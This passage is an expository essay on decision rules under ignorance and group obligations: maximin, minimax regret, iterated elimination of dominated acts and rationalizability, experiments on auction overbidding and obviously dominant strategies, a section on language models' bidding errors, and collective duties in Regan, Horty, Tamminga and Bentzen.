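The standard objection to maximin is that it gives up large gains to avoid tiny losses. It selects an act worth 1 or 10 over one worth 0 or 20, which gives up 10 in one state to gain 1 in the other. It would select the same act if the 20 were 20 million. With Bartha's version and leximin, a tiny change in a payoff can also reverse the choice. Suppose gambling pays $1 million on heads and $5 on tails. Under both rules, an agent ought to gamble if declining pays $5 but decline if it pays $5.01.

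Minimax regret handles such cases better. An act worth 0 or 20 falls short of the alternative by at most 1, while an act worth 1 or 10 may fall short by 10, so the rule selects the first. But neither rule solves the problem of McNamara's driver. The worst result of driving is death, and with the same values as before, the largest regret is a million for driving and 1 for staying home. Both rules therefore forbid her to drive, however rarely anyone runs a red light, whereas dominance only failed to require her to drive.

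Milnor's axioms don't always justify such pessimism. Puppe and Schlag consider a firm that, whatever action it takes, earns 0 or 1 in a recession and 10, 20 or 25 in a boom. No amount is possible in both states, so the symmetry axiom doesn't apply to swapping them. A rule based only on earnings in the boom and a rule based only on earnings in the recession then both satisfy the axioms.

The main objection to minimax regret is that its rankings can flip when we add or remove an act that nobody would choose. Suppose Nora's hose breaks, so she can no longer soak the bed. The best result if Omar stays home is now 7 instead of 9. Watering lightly now falls short of the best result by at most 1, watering well by at most 2 and covering the bed by at most 3. Nora was not going to soak the bed, but losing the option changes her duty from watering well to watering lightly.

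Chernoff's condition rules out this pattern. It says that a choiceworthy act should stay choiceworthy when other options are removed. *ProblemSet1 Decisions Under Ignorance* illustrates a violation with a diner who picks chocolate cake over lemon cake and ice cream, then switches to lemon cake on hearing that the ice cream has run out.

A defender can reply that soaking was never irrelevant, because it showed how much Nora could lose by choosing something else. As Gulko and Leung point out, adding a dominated act never changes the regrets of the others, because only an act that raises the best result in some state can do so. The reply is fair if the aim is to limit missed opportunities, but less convincing as an account of duty, because a neighbour could then change what Nora ought to do by lending her a hose she will not use.

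It also matters whether regret is a feeling or just a measure of loss. Bonanno (2021), in *Minimax regret with imperfect ex-post knowledge of the state*, considers three acts with these payoffs in dollars:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Act 2 | 1 | 30 | 1 |
| Act 3 | 4 | 18 | 7 |

The largest regrets for acts 1, 2 and 3 are 20, 9 and 12, so the usual rule chooses act 2. Now suppose the agent learns only how much money she receives. Bonanno assumes that she feels regret only if she knows another act would have done better. If she chooses act 1 and gets $10, she cannot tell whether she missed the $30, so she regrets nothing. The largest regret for act 1 is then 5, and the rule chooses act 1. This version of the rule may describe how people protect themselves from disappointment, but a duty should not disappear just because the agent won't find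 out what she lost.

The case for maximin is strongest when other agents are hostile. If an opponent wants Nora to lose and can predict her choice, he will bring about the worst result of whatever she does, so she should choose the act whose worst result is best. Engineers use similar reasoning when they design controllers for hostile surroundings. Even in zero-sum games, the case is incomplete. Hart (1994) cites criticisms by Daniel Ellsberg, and by Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler, of von Neumann and Morgenstern's argument for maximin. One difficulty is that opponents can be careless. Against someone who always shows heads in Matching Pennies, choosing heads or tails with equal probability wins nothing on average, while showing heads wins $1 every time.

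Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, defend maximin outside zero-sum games too. A player needs to know only her own payoffs to use it, and she is sure of her guaranteed minimum even if the others do something unexpected. Pairs of maximin players can also do better than pairs who play a Nash equilibrium. Consider a game in which both players have the same three acts, and each player's own payoffs are:

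| | Other plays A | Other plays B | Other plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play A | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Play B | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Play C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

C is worse than A whatever the other player does. If neither player chooses C, B is better than A, so the only equilibrium is for both to play B and get 3 each. Two maximin players both choose A, because its worst result is 2 while the worst result of B and of C is 0, and each gets 4. A maximin player who meets someone playing B gets only 2, while the other gets 5. Hargreaves Heap and Seven also describe games in which maximin players do better with each other and are not exploited in this way. They prove that when one player has at least two acts and the other at least three, there are games in which mutual maximin beats every equilibrium and still does so after any small enough change in the payoffs. This refutes the claim that maximin always leaves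 its users worse off outside zero-sum games, but it doesn't show how often they do better.

Omar gains nothing from dead seedlings, so Nora has little reason to treat him as an opponent. Maximin still has one advantage over expected utility in her case, because a neighbour can check whether she followed it without knowing what she believed about Omar. But Nora and the neighbour would first have to agree on which states belong in the table. Maximin requires the driver to stay home if her table includes someone running a red light, and to drive if it doesn't.

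## Predicting other agents by ruling out their dominated acts

Which act maximin favoured for the driver depended on the columns in her table. One way to choose the columns is to consider what the other agents want. If they avoid dominated acts, we can delete the columns in which they would choose one, and the smaller table may settle a choice that the full table left open.

Suppose an agent plays a zero-sum game with these winnings:

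| | Opponent plays top | Opponent plays bottom |
|---|---|---|
| First act | 2 | 3 |
| Second act | 1 | 4 |

Neither of her acts dominates the other, so she has no duty under the dominance ought to choose either. But her opponent loses whatever she wins. Depending on her act, he loses 2 or 1 if he plays top and 3 or 4 if he plays bottom, so top strictly dominates bottom for him. If he sees this, he will play top, and she should choose the first act, which then wins her 2 instead of 1.

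Maximin also recommends the first act, but it does not take the opponent's preferences into account. If someone paid him enough to make bottom his dominant act, she could expect him to play bottom, and she would earn 4 by choosing the second act. Maximin would still recommend the first act, which would earn her 3.

In Horty's terms, she has a conditional duty to choose the first act given that the opponent plays top, and her knowledge of his aims gives her reason to accept that condition. This reasoning doesn't help the driver much, because running a red light saves time when the road is clear. For the other drivers, stopping therefore does not dominate running the light, and we cannot delete the column in which they run it.

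### Eliminating acts in rounds

Deleting one player's acts can make another player's acts dominated, so we can repeat the process. Suppose two ice cream sellers each choose one of five spots along a beach, at the same moment. Ten customers sit at each spot. They walk to the nearer seller, or split evenly if both are equally near. One seller's customers are:

| | Rival at 1 | Rival at 2 | Rival at 3 | Rival at 4 | Rival at 5 |
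|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spot 1 | 25 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| Spot 2 | 40 | 25 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| Spot 3 | 35 | 30 | 25 | 30 | 35 |
| Spot 4 | 30 | 25 | 20 | 25 | 40 |
| Spot 5 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 25 |

Spot 2 strictly dominates spot 1, and spot 4 strictly dominates spot 5. Spot 3 does not dominate spot 2 yet, because spot 2 does better if the rival is at spot 1. But the rival has the same table, so he won't choose either end. Once we delete the first and last columns, spot 3 strictly dominates both of its neighbours, and we can predict that both sellers will set up in the middle.

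Each round requires stronger assumptions about what the players believe. To avoid the ends, a seller only needs to want customers. To settle on the middle, she must also believe that her rival avoids the ends. On a beach with 99 spots, the same argument removes two spots per round, so it takes 49 rounds to reach the middle. The last round relies on a chain of 48 beliefs about beliefs.

Game theorists usually assume all of these beliefs at once, as common knowledge of rationality, which means that every player is rational, every player knows this, every player knows that every player knows it, and so on without end. The players must also have common knowledge of the table. These are strong assumptions to make about two ice cream sellers. If an observer were 90% sure of each step, and the steps were independent, he could be 81% sure of a two-step prediction but less than 1% sure of a 49-step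 one.

### When the order of elimination matters

The sellers eliminated only strictly dominated acts. Eliminating acts that are merely dominated can go wrong, even in the well-drained garden. Watering dominates staying home for both Nora and Omar. If Nora assumes that Omar will not choose a dominated act, she deletes the column in which he stays home. Both of her acts are then worth 10, so she no longer has a reason to water. Omar can reason the same way about her, and if both then stay home, the bed dies.

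Watering was better only because the other person might stay home. If Nora and Omar each assume that nobody chooses a dominated act, each rules out the other staying home and so no longer has a reason to water rather than stay home.

The order of elimination matters too. If we delete Omar's dominated act first, we predict that he will water and that Nora may do either. If we delete hers first, we predict the reverse, and if we delete both together, we predict that both will water. All three predictions save ten seedlings. In the next game, the order also changes what a player receives. The first number in each cell is the first player's payoff and the second number is the second player's:

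| | Second player goes left | Second player goes right |
|---|---|---|
| First player goes up | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| First player stays in the middle | 1, 1 | 2, 1 |
| First player goes down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

The middle act dominates both up and down, but the table doesn't determine the correct order for deleting them. If we delete up first, right dominates left for the second player, because right always gives him 1, while left may give him 0. We then delete left, and the first player gets 2. If we delete down first, left dominates right by the same reasoning, and the first player gets 1. If we delete up and down together, the second player gets 1 whichever act he chooses, so we cannot predict his move.

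In a finite game, deleting strictly dominated acts ends with the same table whatever order we use. Suppose act K strictly dominates act L. If we delete some of the other players' acts, K is still better than L in every column that remains. We delete K only if a third act strictly dominates it, and that act strictly dominates L too. So once we can delete L, we can still delete it later. If K dominates L, but not strictly, we may delete the only columns in which K was better, which leaves a tie.

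Strict elimination is therefore a safer basis for prediction, but it supports fewer predictions. We can't use it to predict whether Nora or Omar will water the well-drained bed.

### Rationalizable acts

In 1984 Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce independently worked out which acts remain possible if we assume only common knowledge of rationality. They called these acts rationalizable. A rationalizable act is a best reply to some belief about the other players that gives weight only to acts that are themselves best replies to beliefs of the same kind. In a finite game with two players, these are the acts that remain after repeatedly eliminating every act that is strictly dominated by another act or by a mixture of acts.

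On the beach, only the middle spot is rationalizable. Every act is rationalizable in Matching Pennies, where the first player wants the sides to match and the second wants them to differ. The first player may show heads because she expects the second to show heads. He may show heads because he expects her to show tails, and she may show tails because she expects him to show tails. He may show tails because he expects her to show heads, which is the act we started with. So knowing that both players are rational doesn't help an observer predict what either will do.

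Rationalizable beliefs can also be wrong. In "Bach or Stravinsky", one person may go to the Bach concert and the other to the Stravinsky concert, each confident of finding the other there. This outcome is not a Nash equilibrium, because either person would do better by switching concerts.

Even a prediction based on strict dominance can be dangerous to rely on. Suppose a risky act pays 10 if the opponent avoids a strictly dominated act and −1,000 if he chooses it, while a safe act pays 9 either way. An agent who rules out the dominated act will choose the risky one, since 10 is more than 9. But by expected utility, she should do so only if the chance that her opponent chooses the dominated act is below one in 1,010, or about 0.1%. So before relying on the prediction, she needs to know how often real agents choose dominated acts.

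### Bidding more than the prize is worth

Second-price auctions are a good way to test whether people avoid dominated acts, because bidding exactly what the prize is worth to you is dominant. Kagel and Levin (1993), in *Independent Private Value Auctions*, ran this test with business and economics students at the University of Houston. In each round, five or ten students bid for a single item. The experimenters drew a separate value for each student at random between $0 and $28.30, and the winner earned their own value minus the price in real money. After each round, everyone saw all the bids and the corresponding values.

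Kagel and Levin also ran first-price auctions, in which winners pay their own bid and should bid below their value, and third-price auctions, in which winners pay the third-highest bid and theory recommends bidding above it. With five bidders, the bids were:

| Auction | Below value | Within 5 cents of value | Above value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | 92.1% | 7.5% | 0.4% |
| Second-price | 5.7% | 27.0% | 67.2% |
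| Third-price | 4.2% | 6.1% | 89.8% |

A prediction that the second-price bidders would choose their dominant act would have been wrong almost three times in four. It would have been more accurate to predict bids about a dollar above their value, because the students mostly added a fixed amount. Since that amount did not depend on the value, the pattern counts against one simple explanation, that students with low values were bidding up the price out of rivalry. The students' bids did respond to the rules, though, in the direction that theory predicts.

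Kagel and Levin think the students overbid because the dominance is hard to see. A bidder has to ask what she gains when she wins only because she bid above her value, and people don't naturally ask this. They learn little from experience because most overbids don't lose money. With five bidders, winners lost money about a quarter of the time, so the average bidder lost money in only about 5% of auctions. Only two of 21 students finished a session by bidding exactly their value for five or more rounds in a row. Georganas, Levin and McGee (2016), in *Optimistic Irrationality and Overbidding in Private Value Auctions*, model bidders who know that a higher bid can bring gains or losses, but who overestimate how much it helps them win or underestimate what it may cost.

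Overbidding can be rational in Pearce's sense. If a bidder is certain that no rival will bid between $10 and $11, bids of $10 and $11 are equally good for her, so $11 is a best reply. These results therefore count against predicting that people will avoid dominated acts, but they don't show that people choose strictly dominated ones.

### Dominance that is easy to see

Some dominant strategies are easier to recognize than others. In an ascending clock auction, the price rises and each bidder decides when to quit. The last bidder left wins and pays the price at which the final rival quit. Choosing when to quit amounts to choosing a bid in a second-price auction, so staying until the price reaches your value is dominant. Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, explains why people nevertheless play the clock auction better than the second-price auction.

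Li calls a strategy obviously dominant if its worst result is at least as good as the best result of any alternative, counting from the first point where the two call for different moves. Suppose the item is worth $10 to a bidder and the clock shows $6. Quitting gives her nothing, and staying with a plan to quit at $10 gives her nothing at worst. Once the price is above $10, quitting still gives her nothing, while staying gives her nothing at best and may lose her money.

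Sealed bids fail this test. A bid of $11 might win at a price of $6 and earn $4, while a bid of $10 might lose and earn nothing. To see that bidding $11 is never better, the bidder has to compare the two bids against each possible set of rival bids. The student with the hard or easy examiner has to make the same kind of comparison, so studying dominates slacking but does not obviously dominate it.

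Li proves that the obviously dominant strategies are exactly those that a person can recognize as dominant without this column-by-column reasoning. Such a person knows which results each strategy may have, but not which results of different strategies correspond to the same actions by others. Li also proves that a rule has an obviously dominant version exactly when an organizer can carry it out using only promises that each participant can check alone. A bidder in a sealed-bid auction who suspects the auctioneer of inventing a rival bid just below hers has a reason to bid less. In a clock auction, she should stay in until the price reaches her value, even if some of her rivals are fake.

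To test the theory, Li recruited 144 students at Ohio State University and put them in groups of four. Some groups played ten rounds of sealed second-price auctions, and the others ten rounds of clock auctions. Each group then played a less familiar version of its auction, in which the winner had to beat the second-highest bid by a hidden random amount of up to $3. In the last task, groups divided four cash prizes. Either everyone submitted a ranked list and a computer assigned the prizes in order of priority, or they took turns picking from what was left. Favoring larger prizes is dominant in both versions, but it is obviously dominant only when players take turns.

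For the auctions, the table shows the average gap between the second-highest bid and the second-highest value. For the prizes, it shows how often the final division differed from the one that dominant play would have produced:

| Task and rounds | Dominant, but not obviously | Obviously dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Standard auction, rounds 1–5 | $8.04 | $3.19 |
| Standard auction, rounds 6–10 | $4.99 | $1.77 |
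| Unfamiliar auction, rounds 1–5 | $3.99 | $1.83 |
| Unfamiliar auction, rounds 6–10 | $3.69 | $1.29 |
| Prizes, rounds 1–5 | 43.3% | 7.8% |
| Prizes, rounds 6–10 | 28.9% | 6.7% |

The errors in the ranking task are the most surprising, because the students could see each prize's value and had no reason to guess what others wanted. 29% of the lists were wrong, and the most common mistake was to put the second-best prize first. Higher stakes didn't help. When Li later ran a single round with 404 new participants and prizes twelve times as large, the division was wrong in 40% of games with lists and 8% of games with turns.

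These experiments are strong evidence that presentation matters, but less clear evidence for Li's explanation of why. *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) cites a later experiment by Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch that tested the features of a clock auction separately. Seeing the price rise and learning when rivals dropped out both improved bidding. Letting bidders decide as the price rose, which makes the dominance obvious, added no significant improvement.

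### Applicants who turn down funding

People also choose dominated acts when their careers are at stake. Many schemes for matching applicants to programs use deferred acceptance. Each applicant ranks the programs, and each program provisionally holds the applicants it ranks highest. Rejected applicants move on to the next program on their list. An early rejection does not harm an applicant's chances further down the list, so ranking the programs truthfully is dominant.

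Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer, in *"Strategic" Behavior in a Strategy-proof Environment*, studied applicants to graduate psychology programs in Israel, who could rank a program's funded and unfunded positions separately. A large fraction ranked the unfunded position higher, even though the organizers had told applicants in many ways that truthful ranking was safe.

It is hard to believe that these applicants preferred to go without funding, because the funding came with no conditions and was a sign of ability, and the lists were never made public. The published version, *The Limits of Incentives in Economic Matching Procedures*, adds survey evidence of other kinds of misreporting.

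Weaker applicants misreported more often, so their reports are the hardest to predict from dominance alone. This pattern fits the best-reply theorems, because an applicant who is certain that she won't get funding loses nothing by ranking the funded position lower. She gains nothing either, and if she is wrong about her chances, she may give up money. Some applicants may also have believed that asking for funding would hurt their chances, despite being told otherwise.

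### Language models as bidders

Language models don't all make the same mistakes as people. Zhu and colleagues deliberately chose four models that could follow the rules of an auction but still made errors. In each auction, three bidders had values between $0 and $49. On average, the models' bids differed from their values by these amounts:

| Model | Sealed second-price auction | Clock auction |
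|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.60 | −$1.20 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.30 | −$0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.30 | −$0.30 |

The clock brought all four models closer to dominant play, as it did for people, but the models bid too low, while the Houston students bid too high. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found the same difference in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, which compares five models with published experiments on people. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a small Llama model mostly bid below value, and GPT-5-mini bid almost exactly at value. Only Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to overbid as people do, though it made errors in both directions.

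The models wrote a short plan before each bid, and these plans help explain the low bids. Many planned to bid just below their value to keep a profit margin. That makes sense when winners pay their own bid, but Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-4o used much the same approach whatever the rule. On average, it bid 82% of its value in first-price auctions and 88% in second-price and third-price auctions. But the students' bids moved from below value to above it as the rule changed.

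Zhu and colleagues then added advice to the instructions. When told to identify and eliminate dominated bids, the models wrote about dominance in 20.5% of plans, up from none, but their bids did not detectably improve. Asking them what they expected the other players to do raised the average error from $3.16 to $3.93. Setting out what happens if a bid wins or loses lowered the error from $3.20 to $1.29, though this result falls just short of statistical significance after a correction for all twenty kinds of advice tested.

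In a matching task, the models ranked 4.2% of school pairs in the wrong order. Telling them that a rejection only redirects an application reduced that share to 0.2%. Similar reassurance left many of the Israeli applicants unconvinced.

The plans are useful for predicting bids, but not as a test of understanding. When a plan included a dollar amount, the bid almost always matched it closely. But when Zhu and colleagues told the models that a bid determines whether they win and not what they pay, the average error fell to $1.95, even though this point appeared in none of the 600 plans. An observer should therefore use the number in a plan to predict the bid, but not treat the word "dominant" as evidence that the model understands.

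Newer models do much better under the standard rules. Bids from GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash differed from their values by an average of only 3 cents. Zhu and colleagues then reworded the rules without changing them, describing the second-highest bid as a "price to win" set by the other bidders. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini still bid exactly their value, but Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose from zero to $8.70. In many of its plans, it correctly derived the best bid for a first-price auction, although the rules described a second-price auction.

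One model's record is also weak evidence of how another will behave, even when both come from the same company. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reports an auction in which truthful bidding is dominant. The winning bid was truthful in all 30 trials with Llama 4 Scout but in one of 30 with Llama 3.1 8B.

### When a dominant act supports a prediction

An observer has the best grounds for a prediction when he knows what the agent wants and the agent can see that an act is best without comparing hypothetical cases. Picking the largest prize on the table meets both conditions. Ranking the same prizes on a list does not meet the second, although putting the largest first is still dominant. To predict a language model, the observer also needs a record of how that particular model behaves under the wording it will face.

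Outcomes are often easier to predict than acts. In Li's single-round game with lists, 33% of participants submitted a wrong list, yet 60% of games ended in the division that dominant play produces, because many mistakes concerned prizes that the participant was never going to get. If every mistake had changed the division and the mistakes were independent, only about 20% of games would have ended that way. Similarly, both Llama models produced an efficient result in all 30 trials, even though one of them almost never bid its true value. Dominance is therefore more reliable for predicting who will get the item than for predicting the bids.

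How reliable the prediction has to be depends on how much the agent would lose if it were wrong. The agent choosing between a safe 9 and a gamble on 10 or −1,000 needs an error rate below about 0.1%. Even when Li's students simply took turns picking prizes, about 7% of games went wrong. The last of the four students had no choice left, so more than 2% of free choices were mistakes. GPT-5 did better, with no measurable error in 603 sealed bids, but that result is still consistent with an error rate of about 0.5%. Neither record shows an error rate below 0.1%, so she should take the 9 against either opponent.

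## Groups: coordination failures and prisoner's dilemmas

Dominance reasoning evaluates one agent's options at a time and treats the other agents' possible actions as columns in that agent's decision table. When several agents all follow the rule, it can fail by permitting each of them to act in ways that together produce the worst result, or by requiring each of them to do something that leaves them all worse off.

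### Whiff and Poof

The usual example of the first failure comes from the philosopher Donald Regan's *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980). Whiff and Poof each have a button, and neither can influence what the other does:

| | Poof pushes | Poof doesn't push |
|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff doesn't push | 0 | 6 |

The numbers measure how good the whole result is, so Whiff and Poof want the same thing. Pushing is better for Whiff if Poof pushes, and not pushing is better if Poof doesn't. The same is true for Poof. Neither act dominates the other for either of them, so neither has a duty to push or a duty not to. If one pushes and the other doesn't, both have complied with the dominance ought and the result is 0.

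Orthodox act utilitarianism, which judges each act given what the other person actually does, is stricter. If only Whiff pushes, both act wrongly, because Whiff could have raised the result to 6 by not pushing and Poof could have raised it to 10 by pushing. But if neither pushes, both act rightly, since a lone push would turn 6 into 0. Regan argues that everyone can always comply with act utilitarianism and produce the best joint result, but they can also comply and produce a worse one, as Whiff and Poof do when neither pushes.

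It seems obvious that both should push. Regan agrees, but says the act-utilitarian principle doesn't make this obvious, because that principle tells Whiff not to push if Poof doesn't. Another argument is that Whiff and Poof are in the same position, so they should do the same thing, and the best thing for both to do is push. The same reasoning would give the wrong answer for the badly drained bed, where Nora and Omar save six seedlings if both water and ten if only one does. Regan uses a table with the same structure to reject the argument.

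Under expected utility, Whiff pushes if he thinks Poof is more than 37.5% likely to push. But if Whiff puts that probability at 50%, and Poof thinks Whiff is only 30% likely to push, Whiff pushes, Poof doesn't, and they get 0. They do better under minimax regret. Both push, because pushing falls short of the best result by at most 6, while not pushing can fall short by 10. At the badly drained bed, though, both neighbours water under the same rule, and they lose four seedlings as a result.

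### The prisoner's dilemma

The second failure arises when each agent counts only their own payoff. The police hold two prisoners in separate cells, and each can stay silent or confess. The first number in each cell is the first prisoner's payoff, counting each year in prison as −1, and the second number is the second prisoner's:

| | Second stays silent | Second confesses |
|---|---|---|
| First stays silent | −1, −1 | −10, 0 |
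| First confesses | 0, −10 | −6, −6 |

Confessing shortens the first prisoner's sentence by one year if the second stays silent and by four years if the second confesses. Confessing therefore strictly dominates staying silent, and the same is true for the second prisoner. If we apply the dominance ought to these private payoffs, each prisoner has a duty to confess. If both do, they each serve six years instead of the one year they would serve if both stayed silent.

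Most of the additions to dominance don't help here. Maximin and minimax regret both select confessing, and so does expected utility if each prisoner treats the other's choice as independent of their own. (Near-identical prisoners raise the same question as Newcomb's problem.) Trust doesn't help either, because a prisoner who trusts the other to avoid dominated acts will expect the other to confess.

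The conflict disappears under Horty's shared values, as it does for Lewis's two people and the $1,000. The prisoners serve 2 years in total if both stay silent, 10 if one confesses and 12 if both do, so staying silent strictly dominates confessing if both judge outcomes by the total. Regan similarly rejects attacks on act utilitarianism that rest on an analogy with the prisoner's dilemma.

When values are shared and everyone has finitely many acts, the dominance ought never forbids every best joint result. If one agent's act in a best result is dominated, we can replace it with an undominated act that dominates it. The result cannot get worse, so it is still best, and we can do the same for each other agent until no one's act is dominated. With shared values, then, the rule can fail a group only by also permitting joint results that are not best.

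### What a group ought to do

Horty also applies dominance to groups. A joint act consists of one act for each member, and the states are the possible moves of everyone outside the group. A group ought to see to it that A when every undominated joint act guarantees A.

Whiff and Poof are the only agents, so the pair faces only one state. The joint act in which both push is worth 10 and dominates the other three, so the pair ought to see to it that both push. It follows that the pair ought to see to it that Whiff pushes, although Whiff himself has no duty to push.

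A member can also have a duty that the group lacks. Nora has a duty to water the well-drained bed, because watering dominates staying home. But the pair has no duty to see to it that she waters, since ten seedlings also survive if Omar waters alone. Tamminga and Hindriks (2019), in *The irreducibility of collective obligations*, prove that we cannot, in general, infer a member's duty from the group's or the group's from a member's.

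They also prove that a group's duties never contradict those of a smaller group within it. For example, if the pair ought to see to it that Whiff pushes, Whiff cannot have a duty not to push. The proof uses the replacement argument again. If a smaller group's part in an undominated joint act is dominated, we can replace it with a better part without making the joint act dominated, so both groups can always fulfil their duties together.

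Tamminga and Hindriks assume that all the duties hold at the same moment and come from the same moral code, so their result doesn't apply to prisoners with private payoffs. They also classify each outcome as either ideal or not ideal, which is too coarse for Whiff and Poof. If only the outcome worth 10 is ideal, pushing can lead to an ideal outcome and not pushing can't, so pushing dominates and Whiff has a duty to push. If the outcome worth 6 is also ideal, the pair no longer has a duty to push. We need at least three grades of value to describe the case, but the definition of group duty and the replacement argument work just as well with numerical values.

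Any set of people counts as a group in this theory, even strangers on a train. Three people form seven groups, counting each person as a group of one, and twenty people form more than a million. Some philosophers object that strangers with no way of deciding together cannot have a duty as a group. If they are right, a "group duty" among strangers is better understood as a standard for judging what they did than as an instruction, because there may be nobody who could receive it.

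### Groups that overlap

Group duties can contradict each other when two groups share some members but neither contains the other. In an example from Tamminga and Hindriks, Angela and Bob can save someone drowning far from shore by swimming out together, and Bob and Charlotte can do it with a motorized dinghy that only Charlotte can operate. The pair of Angela and Bob ought to see to it that Bob swims out, because swimming together guarantees the rescue whatever Charlotte does, but the pair of Bob and Charlotte ought to see to it that he doesn't.

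Bob has no duty of his own either way, since each choice works only if the right partner joins him. The three together ought to ensure that the person survives, but they have no duty about which method to use. Tamminga and Hindriks prove that, in general, when two groups have contradictory duties about something, no group that contains both has a duty about it. They also prove that groups with no members in common never have contradictory duties.

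This kind of conflict is hard to see as a moral dilemma. If Angela and Bob swim out and save the person, Bob and Charlotte have failed in their duty as a pair, yet nothing has gone wrong. They had that duty only because, as a pair, they couldn't count on Angela.

In *Moral conflicts between groups of agents* (2008), Kooi and Tamminga sort conflicts by how many groups and how many moral codes they involve. They allow duties "in the interest of" a particular group, so different interests can generate different codes. With one group and one code, conflict is impossible, because any undominated joint act fulfils all the group's duties. The rescue involves two groups and one code. The prisoner's dilemma shows how a single agent can face a conflict between two codes. The first prisoner ought to confess in the interest of that prisoner alone, but ought to stay silent in the interest of the pair,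 measured by total years. The logic makes this conflict explicit but does not determine whose interest counts.

### Cooperating with whoever cooperates

In Regan's own solution, cooperative utilitarianism, each agent first identifies the others who are willing and able to cooperate in producing the best results. The agent then does their part in the best plan for that group, given how everyone outside it behaves.

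If Whiff and Poof both follow this theory, each identifies the other as a cooperator, both push, and they get 10. If Poof isn't cooperating, Whiff ought to do whatever Poof does, so they get 6 if Poof doesn't push. They can end up with 0 only if neither follows the theory. Regan calls a theory adaptable if the agents who follow it, however many there are, always produce the best result they can as a group, given what the others do.

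Regan argues that no theory of the form "do the act that…" can be adaptable. The dominance ought has this form. In his example of Whiff and Poof, if Poof doesn't push, an adaptable theory must tell Whiff not to push, since that is the best he can do. If Whiff doesn't push, it must tell Poof the same. So when neither pushes, both comply, but as a group they miss the best result. Regan avoids the problem by also requiring agents to look for partners, so if both sit still without looking, neither has complied.

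This requirement is also the theory's weak point, because Whiff is a cooperator only if he correctly identifies the other cooperators, and whether Poof is one depends on whether Poof correctly identifies Whiff. The philosopher Jonathan Harrison dismissed an earlier version of the idea as either circular or self-contradictory. Regan spends two chapters arguing that it is neither.

Even if the logic is sound, Whiff needs some way to find out about Poof. If they are in separate rooms with no telephone, he may be unable to do what the theory requires. Finding out can also reduce the total value of the outcome. If it does so by more than 4 units, the pair would do better to leave both buttons alone. Regan's definition of adaptability doesn't count such losses, and Regan describes the book as mainly concerned with theory, not practice.

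### Trusting others to avoid dominated acts

Bentzen (2011), in *Deontic Reasoning with Incomplete Trust*, stays closer to Horty and derives a series of oughts by eliminating dominated acts in rounds. At the first level of trust, agents have the duties that follow from dominance. At the second, each agent also trusts the others to avoid dominated acts, and at the third, each also trusts the others to have this trust.

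One of Bentzen's examples is a hold-up. The victim can resist or submit, and a bystander can help or stay away:

| | Bystander helps | Bystander stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Victim resists | 4 | 1 |
| Victim submits | 3 | 2 |

The worst result is that the victim resists alone and the robber tortures him to death. Neither of the victim's acts dominates the other, so he has no duty at the first level. But for the bystander, helping strictly dominates staying away. At the second level, the victim trusts the bystander to help, so he ought to resist.

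A second example needs three levels of reasoning. A doctor must fetch medicine from town, on foot or by boat, and a guide can join her or stay home. Abandoning the trip is dominated for the doctor. If the guide trusts her to go, he ought to join her, because he is useful on either route. If she trusts him to reason this way, she ought to take the boat, which is her best option if he comes but worse than walking if he stays home.

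Bentzen proves that agents never lose a duty when they move to a higher level of trust. This avoids one problem with elimination, which is that Nora and Omar could each decide not to water the well-drained bed because they trust the other to do it. Bentzen removes both neighbours' dominated acts at the same time and never restores them, so both keep the duty to water and the bed survives. The method doesn't explain why Nora should still go once she is sure that Omar will.

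Bentzen's rule uses only the ranking of the outcomes, so the victim's duty to resist is the same however terrible the torture would be. But a victim who isn't completely sure they can rely on the bystander may reasonably refuse to resist.

Whiff and Poof can't predict each other's choices by trusting each other to avoid dominated acts. Bentzen tests the rule on two friends who cannot reach each other and must each decide whether to go to town. The result is worth 3 if both go, 2 if both stay home and 1 if only one goes. This case has the same structure as the case of the buttons. No act is dominated, so there is nothing to remove in the first round or any later one.

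Bentzen suggests extending the theory to trust in groups. If Whiff could trust Poof to do his part in the pair's only undominated joint act, Whiff ought to push. But Bentzen points out that this would still fail if both staying home were as good as both going to town, because there would then be two best joint acts. Two drivers who must swerve to avoid each other face the same problem, because both going left works as well as both going right.

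### Making a plan

A group plan can settle such ties. In *Collective obligations, group plans and individual actions*, Tamminga and Duijf study groups whose members design and publicly adopt a plan that selects one or more of the group's undominated joint acts. Tamminga and Hindriks say that each member then has a "member obligation" to do their part. They distinguish this obligation from the individual duties that dominance supports.

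If Whiff and Poof adopt the plan that both push, each has a member obligation to push, and they get 10 if both do. The plan gives Whiff a reason to delete the column in which Poof doesn't push, and pushing dominates in the table that remains.

A plan coordinates the members of a group only if every combination of individual acts it allows is an undominated joint act. Suppose Angela and Bob can save the drowning person if both swim or if both take a boat, but not if they split up. The plan "swim together or take the boat together" doesn't help, because Angela may swim while Bob takes the boat. The easiest way to avoid this is to pick one undominated joint act.

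A plan may also assign a member a dominated act. Nora and Omar might agree that Omar will water the well-drained bed tonight while Nora stays home. This plan is acceptable because it is one of the pair's best joint acts, but it gives Nora a member obligation to stay home while her individual duty is still to water. Tamminga and Hindriks allow that the reasons for either kind of obligation may outweigh those for the other. Following the plan saves Nora a walk, so it seems sensible if Omar is reliable. If she has real doubts about him, it is better for her to follow dominance reasoning and water.

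Tamminga and Hindriks assume without proof that members who adopt a plan for a morally important purpose are obliged to carry it out. That seems right, since the others are relying on them. It is harder to say who must make a plan. Tamminga and Hindriks cite Virginia Held's view that even a random collection of people can be morally responsible for failing to decide what to do. But Horty's rule doesn't require Whiff to telephone and propose a plan. Whether a call helps depends on what both agents choose later, and later choices are not part of the state. Calling doesn't dominate not calling, because calling may still end in 0 and not calling may end in 10.

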